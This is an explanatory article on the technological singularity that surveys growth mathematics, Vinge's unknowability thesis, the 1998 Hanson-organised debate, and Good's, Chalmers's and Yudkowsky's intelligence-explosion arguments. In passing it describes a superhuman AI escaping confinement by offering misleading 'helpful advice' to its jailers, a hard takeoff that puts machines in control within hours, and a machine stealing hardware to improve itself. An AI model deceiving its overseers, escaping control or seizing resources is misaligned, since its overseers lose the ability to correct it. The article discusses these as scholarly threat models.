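# The technological singularity: Robin Hanson, other futurists, and the dispute over what the idea means

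## Where the word came from and what it means in mathematics

The technological singularity is a supposed future event in which technology, usually machine intelligence, divides human history into a before and an after. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers took up the idea first, and inventors and economists followed, but they disagree about what would change. Some mean that people could no longer foresee what comes next, while others mean a runaway increase in machine intelligence or a jump in economic growth. The word comes from mathematics, where it has a definite meaning that fits only some of these claims.

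In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or lacks a property it has nearby, such as a slope. The usual example is y = 1/x. At x = 0.1 the value of y is 10, at x = 0.001 it is 1,000, and as x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit. At zero, y is undefined because division by zero has no meaning. A singularity need not involve infinity, though. The function y = |x|, the distance of x from zero, has a value of 0 at x = 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there and therefore no slope. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to spread the word, used this broader sense. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the choice by analogy with a place where "some regularity property is lost", and added that nothing there has to become infinite.

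Physics supplied a second picture, the black hole. When a sufficiently massive star collapses at the end of its life, general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) predicts that its matter ends up in a point of zero size and infinite density, which physicists call the singularity. The event horizon, some distance out, is the boundary from within which nothing can escape, not even light. The equations fail at the singularity, and an article from the Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that prediction breaks down there. An outside observer cannot see past the event horizon, although nothing is infinite at the horizon itself.

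Vinge's first article on the technological singularity compared the future to the centre of a black hole. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that the metaphor refers to the event horizon, the black hole's edge, and not to a point of infinity.

### Growth with and without a singular date

Most arguments about the singularity are arguments about growth, and here the mathematical sense is strict. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies the term to a quantity whose growth rate goes to infinity. One equation is enough to separate growth that does this from growth that does not:

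dx/dt = x^k

Here x is the size of whatever is growing (a population, an economy, the power of computers), t is time, and dx/dt is the speed at which x increases. The fixed number k measures how strongly growth depends on current size. Dividing both sides by x gives growth as a fraction of current size, or the percentage growth rate, which is x^(k−1). How x changes over time depends on whether this rate falls, holds steady or rises as x gets bigger. In the cases below, x starts at 1 when t = 0.

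If k = 1/2, the solution is x = (1 + t/2)², so x grows forever at an increasing speed, but its percentage growth rate falls. The first doubling, from 1 to 2, takes 0.83 units of time. The next takes 1.17 and the one after that 1.66, each about 1.4 times as long as the last. For any k below 1, doubling times also lengthen by a constant ratio, which depends on k.

With k = 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant. This is exponential growth, like that of a bank account with a fixed interest rate. The solution is x = e^t, where e is about 2.718, and every doubling takes about 0.69 units of time. Although x becomes enormous, it is finite at every date, so an exponential curve has no singular date.

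With k = 2, the percentage growth rate is proportional to x, and the solution is x = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time. Because x then grows at twice the percentage rate, the second doubling takes a quarter of a unit, the third an eighth, and so on. These times add up to exactly 1, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 1. This is hyperbolic growth, and it does have a singularity in the mathematician's sense, at a date one can calculate in advance.

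| Time t | x when k = 1/2 | x when k = 1 | x when k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no meaningful value |

Any k above 1 gives the same result, though at a different date. From a starting size of 1, the singular date is t = 1/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for k = 3, 10 for k = 1.1, and 100 for k = 1.01. Calculating such a date from historical data therefore requires a very accurate estimate of k. An error of a few hundredths can move the date a long way, and if the true value of k is 1 or less, there is no singular date.

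No population or economy ever becomes infinite. Nor can one have a negative size, yet the formula for k = 2 gives −1/9 at t = 10. A hyperbolic equation must therefore stop describing the real quantity at some time before the singular date. Forecasters can't tell from the equation what happens instead, which might be a collapse, a levelling-off or a change to another pattern of growth.

The standard and simplest description of growth that levels off is the logistic equation, dx/dt = x(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling set by food, space or the number of possible customers. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x nears K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The result is an S-shaped curve, steepest when x is half of K.

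The logistic curve causes forecasters so much trouble because its early stretch closely resembles exponential growth. If x again starts at 1 and the ceiling is 100, then at t = 1 the logistic curve is at 2.67 and the exponential at 2.72, a gap of under 2 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. At t = 4.6 the logistic curve is at about 50 and the exponential at about 99, and at t = 10 they are at 99.6 and 22,026. Someone with only early data could fit either curve and would have no good way to choose between them. So a long run of exponential growth does not by itself show that the growth will continue.

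### Why an exponential curve has no special point

An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly shoots upward, though popular accounts often use the word "singularity" for such a point. If a quantity doubles every year and a chart ending in 2030 is just tall enough for that year's value, the 2020 value sits at 1/1,024 of the chart's height. The line therefore looks nearly flat for years and then bends sharply upward near the end. If the chart is redrawn to end in 2040 and rescaled to fit, the 2030 value sits at 1/1,024 of the height and the bend moves to the late 2030s. The bend moves because e^(t+s) = e^s × e^t. A step of length s along the curve multiplies every value by the same constant, which is equivalent to changing the vertical scale.

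Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves, showed in "The Singularity Myth" (2006), reproduced on the blog Reconcilosophy (2018), that the apparent bend in an exponential curve depends on the vertical scale. He drew the same exponential function four times, expanding the vertical scale as he went, and the bend moved from time 70 to time 7. He noted that an S-curve, by contrast, has a ceiling and a midpoint that are real features anyone can locate. The technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote in an essay on his site The Technium that the moment when an exponential seems to rise to infinity is always "just about now".

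Their target was Kurzweil, who wrote of technology reaching the "knee of the curve" in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, which depends on the observer. He concedes twice in the chapter that growth rates will stay finite, though critics sometimes accuse him of claiming otherwise, and he places the rupture in how events will look to people who have not enhanced their minds. Kurzweil also holds that information technology grows faster than exponentially, because the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, but even this "double" exponential has a finite value at every date.

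One of Kurzweil's own parables offers a better defence of special moments on an exponential. Lily pads on a lake double in number every few days. The owner sees no danger while they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday, but seven more doublings multiply the pads by 128, and he returns to a full lake. The date the lake fills matters to the fish, but it depends on the size of the lake, not the shape of the curve. A forecaster who wants such a date for technology has to say what threshold corresponds to the size of the lake. The usual candidate is the power of a human brain. The parable also partly supports Modis, because the pads stop multiplying when the lake is full.

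### From an obituary to an economic forecast

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

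That sentence is the only record of the conversation, and later writers have read more into it than it supports. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not say when the conversation took place or which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Kurzweil prints the sentence as a direct quotation of von Neumann and reads it as claiming that progress is exponential. Ulam mentions only acceleration, which does not imply exponential growth, since all three of the cases worked out above accelerate, including the one with k = 1/2.

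"Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point where a function takes almost every possible value in any neighbourhood of the point, however small. Ulam may have intended the allusion. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and it fails at an essential singularity.

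The British mathematician Irving John Good described the mechanism that many people now associate with the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) proposed that machines more capable than any human would design still better machines, a process he named an "intelligence explosion". In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he traces the paper to talks in October 1962 and January 1963.

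Vinge applied the word to intelligent machines. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, by his own account, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, and he put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He gave its best-known formulation at a NASA-sponsored symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He quoted both Ulam and Good in the paper, and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

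Vinge wanted "singularity" to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. In a 1998 reply to critics whose comments the economist Robin Hanson had gathered, he conceded that the word's greatest weakness was that it suggested something going infinite, which he had never meant. One of the critics had proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked it, apart from its religious overtones, but it did not catch on.

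Kurzweil's 2005 book applied the word to a period of extremely rapid technological change that would transform human life irreversibly. Hanson had already used it in the title of a June 1998 paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* He gave it an economist's definition in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008): "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". The arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution both fit that definition, so for Hanson singularities have already happened.

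That leaves four views in circulation under one name:

- Vinge: once minds greater than human ones exist, people can no longer predict or understand what follows.
- Good: once machines can design better machines, their intelligence runs away from ours.
- Kurzweil: technology keeps accelerating along a smooth curve until unenhanced people cannot keep up.
- Hanson: the world economy jumps from one steady exponential growth rate to a much faster one.

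## Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable

In Vinge's version of the singularity, there is a date beyond which people can no longer foresee or understand events. Writers on the subject call this date a prediction horizon. Vinge gave his fullest account of the idea in his 1993 symposium essay but made his boldest statements in interviews, and critics later argued with him about how seriously to take those statements.

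### The 1993 essay

Vinge opened the essay with two flat predictions. Within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly afterwards the human era would end. He saw four routes to it:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
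- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge was more confident that one of the routes would work because there were several. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought it was very likely easier than building a mind from scratch, because the human brain already contains evolution's solutions to the hardest problems. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

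The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave fixed years because Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants thought machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion, because a single neuron might compute far more than most people assumed.

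Vinge argued for a break in history by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which can test changes only on living creatures. People can imagine the results of an action before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would begin a period as different from human history as human history is from animal life.

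That argument is about speed, and fast events can still be intelligible. Vinge's reason for expecting strangeness comes later in the essay, where he distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which differs from ours in kind. To suggest how much that difference might matter, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman beings to exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He doubted that our ideas of good and evil would fit such a world, because they assume separate, lasting minds with limited communication between them.

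The phrase "an opaque wall across the future" comes from a passage Vinge wrote about science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, could once place incomprehensible beings millions of years ahead. By the time Vinge was writing, their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable almost at once. Galactic empires had once seemed to lie beyond the human era, and now even interplanetary ones did. This was a problem for novelists, who need characters whose motives readers can follow. But physicists and economists may still be able to work out much of what they want to know about such a future.

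Vinge went further in interviews than in his 1993 essay. He told Kelly in *Singular Visionary* (1995), an interview for Wired magazine, that he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The goldfish comparison that critics often mention is also absent from the essay. The philosopher Max More gives Vinge's 1997 version in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. It likens our position under ordinary progress to Mark Twain's if he were brought to the present by time machine, and our position after the singularity to a goldfish's. Someone could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, and he would probably love it, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless".

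Complete unknowability is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where Vinge made several predictions about how superhumans would behave. He argued that nobody could safely confine one. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than he did could, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free him. Vinge also expected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

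### The discussion of 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). They included Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian, but none of these four was among the thirteen who sent comments. Vinge replied to the thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hope to extend human life and abilities through technology.

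Vinge remarked that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine equal to a human mind. Most of the thirteen already took superhuman minds seriously, so the group objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, although Hanson and More also disputed how fast intelligence would grow.

Hanson objected mainly to the goldfish comparison, which works only if intelligence is a single scale on which no creature can understand another well above it. He thought the sciences of mind showed many dimensions of ability and one especially important step, from narrow abilities to general ones. Theorists of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and systems that can express only a few. Our ancestors took the step to general abilities when they acquired language. Animals have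 impressive particular skills, but they can do very little to abstract from their experience or tell one another about it. A goldfish fails to understand us because it seems to have no abstract understanding of anything, even of goldfish.

If that is right, any mind that can think abstractly and knows enough about minds can grasp the general nature of another. Hanson allowed that the most capable new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet. But he saw little reason to think that people could not develop these concepts or learn them from someone else, and he pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious thought. He also did not think that complexity alone would prevent understanding, because groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member.

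This kind of generality is of limited use for prediction, because understanding may come decades too late. A person with a pencil and enough paper can in principle carry out any computer program by hand, but at one step a second, a billion steps would take almost 32 years without sleep. An ordinary processor does them in about a second. Still, Hanson identified a real difference between people and goldfish, since no explanation would help a goldfish, while people might only lack the time to finish one.

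Hanson accepted that a greater variety of minds might make the future somewhat harder to see, but he expected "a fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance, as it always has, rather than a wall. He also wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many able people from thinking seriously past a certain point. The researcher Anders Sandberg had likened it to a believer's "It is the Will of God", an answer that ends all inquiry. Many of Vinge's fans, Hanson wrote, regularly scolded those who tried to think further, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them. These effects on discussion are not evidence against unknowability, but they give people a reason to state the claim no more strongly than they can defend it.

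### What people could still predict

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a consequence of the strict claim. If we know little about the world after superintelligence and cannot know more, nobody can tell how an action today would affect that world, so nobody has a reason to try to make the change go well. Such efforts may really be pointless, so Bostrom's argument does not disprove the claim. But Vinge could hardly accept that they are pointless, because in 1993 he had compared people to someone about to start an avalanche, who is free to choose the initial conditions even if the right nudge is hard to find.

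Bostrom then listed things he thought people could predict. One was that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This conflicted with Vinge's view of Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other intelligent life in so large a universe. Vinge had told Kelly that other civilisations might have become too weird to interact with. If Bostrom was right, they would be spreading through space however weird they were. He added that if several independent agents competed, economics should predict parts of their behaviour. An agent that wastes its resources loses ground to its rivals, whatever its goals.

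Bostrom's longest argument was about values. People will make the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence what it wants. Its advanced technology would give it great power to shape the world to its wishes. Bostrom saw no reason for it to drop its most basic aims in favour of worthier ones, because he thought a tendency to rebel was at most a feature of human psychology. The plausible futures might then come down to a fairly small number of "tracks". Each would lead to a world containing as much as possible of something that influential people valued when they built the first superintelligence, so a forecaster would study those people to predict the outcome.

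Bostrom saw several ways this could fail. The makers might mistakenly produce a mind with values they never intended. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe's matter into park benches, although he could not see why anyone would choose to build one. Even if the values were right, people might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would best serve those values, or to imagine how life in such a world would feel. In that last sense, he granted, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The argument depends on how much control the makers have over what they make. Without that control, a forecaster would have to guess which values the mind had ended up with, and those could be almost anything.

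The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event can be predictable without being certain. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. Some things can also be ruled out. Special relativity gives strong grounds for thinking that no signal will ever travel faster than light. Quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have proved that the problem Succinct Circuit Value has no efficient solution on an ordinary or quantum computer. If the theories are right, these limits apply to a superhuman mind too. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could say how political, social and economic institutions would evolve. People forecast those badly even now, and they are what most of us would like to know about.

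In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged during the open debate, the programmer Hal Finney argued that people might predict some simple things about posthumans that mattered to them, even while missing nearly everything in posthuman mental life. He was refining the usual comparison, in which posthumans will be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond that of insects. Insects probably have no "understanding" in our sense at all, but their instincts contain a working model of the world, which lets a butterfly find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. A butterfly treats a person as one more large animal to avoid, which is a fair prediction, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside us, often at our expense, with no idea of what we are thinking.

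Finney's insects had an advantage that people would lack, because natural selection shaped their instincts over a very long time among large animals, whereas the first posthumans would be new to everyone. Even so, an instinct protects only against the dangers that shaped it, so fleeing from large moving bodies does not protect an insect from insecticide. Finney's example shows that a wide gap in intelligence need not cause complete ignorance, but we might still be unable to predict the things that decide whether we survive.

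### How far Vinge gave way

Vinge reduced his position to a mild form, which he thought was still very credible. It holds that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither point requires anything to become infinite or makes the future completely unknowable.

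Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view of general minds. He had intuitions, several of which depended on assumptions about superhumans, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems. He still leaned towards the strong version, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. It would base its decisions on the results of enormous amounts of processing outside its awareness, much as people act on hunches, and would seem to us to have extraordinarily good intuition. We might understand its reasons quite well without knowing where its ideas came from.

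As for the fans, Vinge replied only that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly. He attached his own attempt from 1996, which imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes that join up for hard problems and separate for smaller ones. He compared the nodes to bacteria, which pass genes between very different types, and to companies, whose knowledge can survive after they fail. He called the piece one "possible flavor of unknowability" and marked the phrase as a joke.

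Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the singularity is a horizon nobody ever reaches, because people who become more intelligent can also imagine more. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way, so his claim that the future becomes unknowable covers only people who stay as they are. He explained in a post reproduced by Finney and colleagues that he kept the word "singularity" partly because talk of a horizon implies that the traveller remains the same person. A child grows from an embryo of a few cells, but it would be odd to call the child an embryo that can see further.

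Vinge also made the claim in a stronger form. He later told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. He told the magazine Reason that events beyond it are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". David Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge said he believed more firmly than most people that we cannot see past the event, and repeated his goldfish comparison.

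The strict claim still fails. Nielsen's limits would apply to any mind, and Vinge himself reasoned about what superhumans would do when he argued that a superhuman prisoner would escape. The mild claim holds up, and chess supports it better than the goldfish does. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player could play those moves and be just as strong, so a weaker player cannot predict them all, though he can predict that he will lose. Similarly, people might know what a greater mind wants and expect it to succeed without having any idea how.

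"Less understandable" is a matter of degree, and nobody in the debate offered a way to measure it. Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen, thought the future had already become unpredictable in this sense for most people. Hanson ended the debate dissatisfied with how little the concept specified. The mild claim also implies no particular rate of economic growth. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into a soup of shared thinking abilities. A novelist could not write about such a world, even though its economic output might rise only modestly.

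### Scenarios, signs and dates

During the debate Vinge also ranked the possible outcomes from most to least likely, calling it "really foolish" to bet. He distinguished hard takeoffs from soft ones. As Vinge explained in *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of the 1993 essay with comments he added in 2003, a hard takeoff puts superhumans in control within a few hundred hours, and a soft one takes decades or perhaps more than a century. His order in September 1998, as Finney and colleagues preserve it, was:

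1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, in which a great many small computing units work together over networks.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, level with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its technology are becoming a single organism.

Vinge thought that Metaman would probably arrive very gently. An audience member at a 1982 AI conference had told him that it had happened centuries ago. Vinge gave no probabilities in his list, so it does not show how much more likely he thought the first outcome was than the second. But although he is the person most closely associated with the singularity, he thought only one of the ways it might happen was more likely than its not happening at all.

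To explain how it might fail, he proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Under the Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

E = c × log₁₀ H

E stands for the effectiveness of the software, H for the power of the hardware and c for a constant. Each tenfold increase in H adds the same amount to E. If H starts at a million units, E does not double until H reaches a trillion. With hardware doubling every two years, that takes about 40 years, and the next doubling of E takes about 80. Exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what software can do. Vinge did not claim this principle was true, and he conceded that he had not defined "effectiveness" quantitatively.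 But by 2003 he considered the software problem the strongest argument against a singularity, and regretted that the original essay had passed over it.

Vinge expected large software projects to keep failing if the Counterpoint held, but some would fail in any case, so he thought the way engineers build very large systems was a better sign of whether it did. If they went on specifying every step in advance, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to looser, biological methods whose results they could not fully determine, he thought a singularity was likely on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. He thought people would accept such systems even where lives were at stake, as they had long relied on animals.

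His other signs were social. In 1993 Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner. When he started writing, an idea took decades to spread, and by 1993 it took about eighteen months, although he wondered whether he was just losing his imagination with age. In 1998 he added that the best research organisations would stop running short of scientists and engineers, and that unemployment would count as a sign only if it persisted, not if jobs moved to other sectors. As a contrary sign, he said hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s if designers could not automate their increasingly complex work.

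Engineers have since turned to biology for ideas. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, and their makers train them on data instead of writing out each rule. That counts against the failure Vinge feared most, in which programmers never get past software engineering, but it does not show that training will lead to strong superhumanity. Unemployment is a slower indicator, because it takes years to tell a lasting loss of work from a shift between sectors.

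In 2003 Vinge still called his window of 2005 to 2030 reasonable. He died in March 2024. As of October 2026, a little over four years of the window remain, and nobody has shown a machine that surpasses people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", the standard he gave to Reason. The thirty-year period in the essay's opening prediction ended in March 2023. That prediction is harder to judge because it covered only the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and people can disagree about when those means exist. A slow transition would also make the window harder to judge, because, as Vinge said in his 2005 talk, a soft takeoff would last years and people might dispute when it began and ended.

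Vinge allowed a longer timeline in conversation. When Kelly offered him an imaginary round trip to any date, he chose fifty years ahead, or about 2045. He said that by then the singularity would have happened, or people would probably know in detail why it could not.

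## The intelligence explosion

Vinge's case for a sudden break relied mostly on an analogy with evolution. Good had already given a more direct argument in a single paragraph in 1965. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces Good's version of the idea back to 1959 and quotes an earlier one from the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

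### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

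He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky, whose versions are described below, both end their quotations just before that condition. Writers now call the process recursive self-improvement, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues against this form of the singularity in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

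Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing for step 1 but not against the other steps, since they concern only what would happen once the machine exists. He acknowledged how much he was guessing. He put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

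B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no reason for the figure. Someone who expects each gain in intelligence to cost more than the last would estimate a much higher cost.

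Step 3 also needs more support than Good gave it, because a machine might design better than any human engineer and still be unable to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing reasoning. If people designed the machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design something better than the best machine people could make, and so better than itself. This reasoning covers only the first improvement, because the next machine is designed by a machine. To continue, the argument must assume that each new machine is a better designer than the one that made it. Even then, the improvements might shrink so quickly that they add up to little.

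### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses three labels:

- AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

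With his time limits filled in, the argument runs:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research would count. Good had earlier discussed an example of disinclination from a science-fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually. Chalmers deliberately did not define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would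 have made his conclusion nearly empty. His definition is still imprecise, because he allows that a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the systems never had the ability.

He relies mainly on brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain close enough to reproduce its behaviour, to support premise 1. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it, and that the simulation would be an AI. He also argues that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers with foresight should be able to do the same much faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a minor role because intelligent life may be an extraordinary fluke, and only planets where the fluke happened would have anyone to ask how likely it was.

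Premise 2 depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if engineers can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible. Emulation on its own isn't either, because improving an emulation only makes it more faithful to the original brain. His best support for premise 1, emulation, therefore gives little support to premise 2. He answers that emulated researchers running on fast hardware would speed up the search for an extendible method.

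Chalmers supports premise 3, which contains the explosion, with the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, and each machine then builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such gains, the latest machine would be over 100 times as intelligent as the first machine's makers. The thesis therefore only has to hold for a few dozen generations of one suitable kind of machine.

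He names several ways it might fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or it may not correlate with skill at design. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would then keep improving for ever, but their total gain would be about 21 per cent.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this last possibility as an objection. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers pointed out that his argument stipulates a minimum gain for every generation, which excludes shrinking steps. That answers the charge of faulty logic, but a sceptic would deny the stipulation itself. Chalmers more or less agreed, calling the proportionality thesis "the key issue", and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses had concentrated on it.

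A teacher in one of his Berkeley audiences produced a parody that shows why the thesis needs evidence. Suppose a superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably turn out pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the brain's capacity may limit how far the process could go. The argument has the same form as Good's, so if Good is right about machines, it must be because designing them differs from teaching people.

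### Yudkowsky and the return on thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had taken part in the 1998 discussion and debated the intelligence explosion with Hanson at length in 2008. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats it as a problem about investment. A machine can spend some of its mental work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more mental work. The problem is to work out how much it gets back for what it puts in.

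He separated this from a general speed-up of the economy. In one of Hanson's models, emulated brains do the work and the economy doubles every few months, but no worker is more intelligent than every existing person or tries to invent anyone who is. Such growth would not be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

Yudkowsky introduced the problem with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. The reaction in a uranium pile depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, on average. Below one, it dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The rise was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every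 tenth of a second. Each time Fermi's team had pulled the control rod out a little further, the readings had risen and then levelled off. Fermi knew that they would keep rising this time because he understood how the uranium behaved, whereas someone who only extrapolated from the earlier readings would have expected them to level off again.

Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium, and he stressed that nobody understands thinking as Fermi understood neutrons. He used the pile to distinguish three possible outcomes:

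- In an "intelligence fizzle", each unit of work returns less than one. He gives a case where the return is only the logarithm of the work, the same rule as in Vinge's Counterpoint to Moore's law. With logarithms to base 10, a machine that spends 1,000 units gets 3 back. If it reinvests those, its return rises to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", the return is slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI gradually raises the growth rate, but no single machine contributes more than a sliver of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
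- In an "intelligence explosion", the return is well above one and arrives quickly. The machine rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

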